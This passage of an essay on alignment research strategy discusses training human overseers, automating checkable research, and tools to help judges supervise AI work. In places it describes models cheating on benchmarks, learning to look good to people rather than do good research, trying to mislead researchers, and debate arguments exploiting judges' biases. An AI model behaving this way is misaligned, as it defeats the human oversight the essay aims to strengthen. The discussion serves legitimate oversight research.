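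The model also seems to say that people should start the slow work at once, but this doesn't follow if AGI is near. A 25-year piece that starts in 2027 won't be finished by 2030, so starting it helps only if AI can carry on from where people stop. If AI then works k times as fast as people, a head start of x years brings the end forward by

time saved = x ÷ k

A two-year head start saves eight months if AI is three times as fast, about ten weeks if it is ten times as fast, and two days if it does a year's work in a day. Soares's model should therefore not persuade anyone who accepts the extreme case for waiting.

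Faster AI doesn't shorten some research delays. A commenter on the post about long-horizon research gave the example of ageing, where scientists have to follow people for decades, and AI will have more to work with the longer they have collected data. Similarly, anyone who wants five years of records by 2032 on how trainee overseers' judgment develops has to start collecting them in 2027.

Several people challenged Soares's model itself. One noted that all his examples come from mathematics and theory, while engineers often work in parallel, as they did during wars. The reply was that alignment isn't yet a well-specified engineering problem, and that large numbers of engineers can help only once somebody works out how to approach it. Another commenter thought a complete theory might be unnecessary. If researchers can align today's models well enough, those models can help align slightly better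 ones, as long as the methods always stay ahead of the next model. A third doubted that anyone can tell in advance which research is inherently slow. Together these objections are compatible with some long theoretical projects, but they don't support asking most of the field to do them.

The discussion thread *how to parallelize inherently serial theory work* collects ideas for shortening the slow part. People could take over a theorist's chores, or experts could be on call to answer her questions. One participant suggested a hundred or a thousand small teams, assuming perhaps 1% would succeed. Another traced the idea of making many such bets to a different post by Soares, about alignment researchers who "don't (seem to) stack". If the teams' chances are independent, 100 of them have a 63% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). But even a successful team would need time to do the slow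 work, and 100 teams of four would need more than half of the projected 750 technical researchers.

AI could supply the thousand teams, but copies of one model may all try the same approach. If a thousand copies amount to five independent attempts, their chance of success is about 5%. Trammell thinks a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr, though he expects developers will be able to make AI teams more varied in time. Soares thinks a related reason to keep bringing in people is that a field sometimes needs newcomers who have learned its half-right framework and are young enough to replace it.

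### Choosing projects that train judges

If AI will soon reproduce a project's results, the project's value as training matters more. Suppose one project has results worth 10 and teaches the researcher something worth 2, while another has results worth 4 and teaches her something worth 5. If the results keep their full value, the first project is better, 12 to 9. If AI will make 80% of that value redundant, the second is better, 5.8 to 4. The two are equal at 50%. These numbers are invented, but a mentor could rank real projects the same way.

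By this standard, the best projects give quick verdicts that the trainee can trust, since training time depends on how many verdicts she gets each year. Checking AI-produced research is a good way to get such verdicts. A trainee could take a method that an agent claims will reduce deception, write down whether she expects it to work on a larger model, and then run the test. If a developer published all the attempts from an experiment like Anthropic's with some of the test scores removed, trainees could predict the missing scores and check their predictions the same day.

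Employers would benefit too, because they could see how good each trainee's judgment is. It takes about 25 yes-or-no verdicts to distinguish someone who is right 70% of the time from someone who is guessing. With 25 verdicts, the standard error of a guesser's score is 0.5 ÷ √25 = 0.1, so a score of 70% is two standard errors above chance. A trainee would need more than eight years to produce 25 verdicts at three projects a year, but about one year at two replications a month.

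Replication teaches a trainee to spot claims that fail existing tests, but an overseer's hardest decisions concern claims that have no test yet. To learn to judge those, she also needs at least one longer project in which she chooses the question and argues about what the answer means with somebody who disagrees with her.

Building benchmarks is useful to both camps, since people waiting for AI researchers want good tasks ready for them. *Alignment Research Accelerates AI Progress* exempts benchmarks from its case for waiting, because creating a good one takes deep understanding that AI may not acquire soon. A benchmark for honesty on coding problems, for example, has to detect cheating, which is much of the alignment problem. The designer could plant loopholes and watch whether the model uses them, but a very capable model may cheat in ways she can't imagine. The post concludes that the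 field needs a process for continually updating benchmarks. A trainee who maintains a benchmark would see new ways of cheating as they appear.

The same post warns that practical alignment work often speeds up AI development. Training models on human feedback began as an alignment proposal in 2017 and five years later helped make language models useful. Checking published claims carries less of that risk than inventing new training methods.

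### Automating the easily checked research first

The field would need fewer trained judges if AI could help judge research. Carlsmith proposes first automating research that experiments can check, then using an enormous amount of it to find out how far people can trust AI with conceptual research.

The second step matters because the work people can't easily check limits the overall speedup. Suppose people can easily check 80% of ten years' worth of alignment work, and AI does that part 50 times as fast. That part takes about two months and the rest still takes two years, so the whole is only 4.6 times as fast. If the experiments then teach people how to do the rest three times as fast, the whole takes about ten months and is 12 times as fast.

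Carlsmith would use the automated research to improve two ways of judging AI's work. One is to judge the output with AI's help. For example, people can train an AI to imitate a slow, careful evaluation so that they can repeat it with less effort. The other is to study the AI that produced the output. If an AI trained on easy physics problems does well on harder ones that people can still check, that is some evidence that it will do well on problems they can't check. Researchers can also examine the model's internals for signs that it is trying to mislead them.

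He acknowledges that a large team of ordinary online workers could hardly evaluate new string theory, even with the task divided into small pieces and AIs debating each one. But he wants to check an AI that is only about as good as the best human experts, which he thinks is much easier than checking one far beyond them.

A reader objected that the physics test can't distinguish an AI that has learned to do good research from one that has learned what looks good to people. Both pass at the levels people can check, but only the first passes at the next level. Another reader pointed out that a person can usually confirm a flaw an AI finds in a paper, but can't confirm its report that nothing is missing. Carlsmith replied that other fields have the same problem and that companies have strong reasons to solve it. That helps if a solution for biology carries over to alignment and arrives before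 AI has accelerated everything else.

### Strengthening the human judges

The UK AI Security Institute wants to help people supervise AI better. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, 2026) argues that people make judgments at every stage of alignment training, from choosing data to auditing the finished system, and that researchers have hardly studied how reliable those judgments are. It calls for cognitive and social scientists to work on five bottlenecks. The examples in the table are invented.

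| Bottleneck | What an overseer might experience |
|---|---|
| Biased and context-sensitive judgment | She trusts a weak result because the report is well written |
| Plural and contested values | She and a colleague disagree about whether a model should have refused a request |
| Limited attention and throughput | She has ten minutes for a result that needs an afternoon |
| Limited counterfactual reasoning | She can't tell what the model would have done if nobody had been testing it |
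| Expertise-limited verification | She can't follow the mathematics behind an agent's argument |

Recent work suggests that some of these bottlenecks will be hard to remove. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) studied how people judge debates between AIs about detective stories. The researchers told the models to use argumentative strategies that each targeted one bias, so the study doesn't show that models learn such strategies in training. They caution that the effects may differ in science. But a judge of alignment research often never learns whether she was right, whereas a detective story has a known solution. Bowkis and colleagues also find that debate offers no good way to combine correlated evidence.

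*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes how, even in ordinary use, people stop paying close attention to what they approve when agents keep asking for permission to continue. It attributes this to designs that show people whatever the agent is processing and leave them to make sense of it. More approval steps would probably make the problem worse. An overseer would get more from a tool that groups related decisions and shows her the few that would change her conclusion.

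Another way to strengthen judges is to pair them with AI. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) warns that people are becoming the weak link in oversight, and that AI systems learn the errors people make under time pressure. A human and an AI can do better together than either alone if they make different mistakes. Suppose an overseer and an AI judge each miss 30% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, the pair misses only 9%. If the AI has learned the overseer's blind spots in training, the pair still misses close to 30%.

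### When better tools could make up for too few judges

Suppose that by 2029 AI produces enough alignment work to occupy 2,000 overseers, and the field has 500. Either tools would have to let each overseer check four times as much without missing more flaws, or AI judges would have to reliably check three quarters of the work. Carlsmith's plan and the Institute's programme could each help, but only under certain conditions.

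The tools would have to work on fuzzy tasks. Researchers can test them on problems with known answers, such as the detective stories, but they then need some reason to think the tools will also be accurate on problems without known answers. AI judges would also need to make different mistakes from both the overseers and the agents whose work they judge, which is doubtful if all the AIs come from the same developer.

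A research programme that starts in 2027 and takes two years to produce a tested tool would finish in 2029, when a trainee who started at the same time would also be ready. The tool would then help every overseer at once, while each trainee adds one overseer. But the researchers have to test the tool on people who can already judge alignment research, while those people's time is still scarce.

The two approaches also address different shortages. A tool that saves attention lets 500 overseers do the work of more people, but it doesn't help if none of them can understand the argument they are reviewing. In that case, the field needs either progress on expertise-limited verification or overseers who have studied the problem for years.
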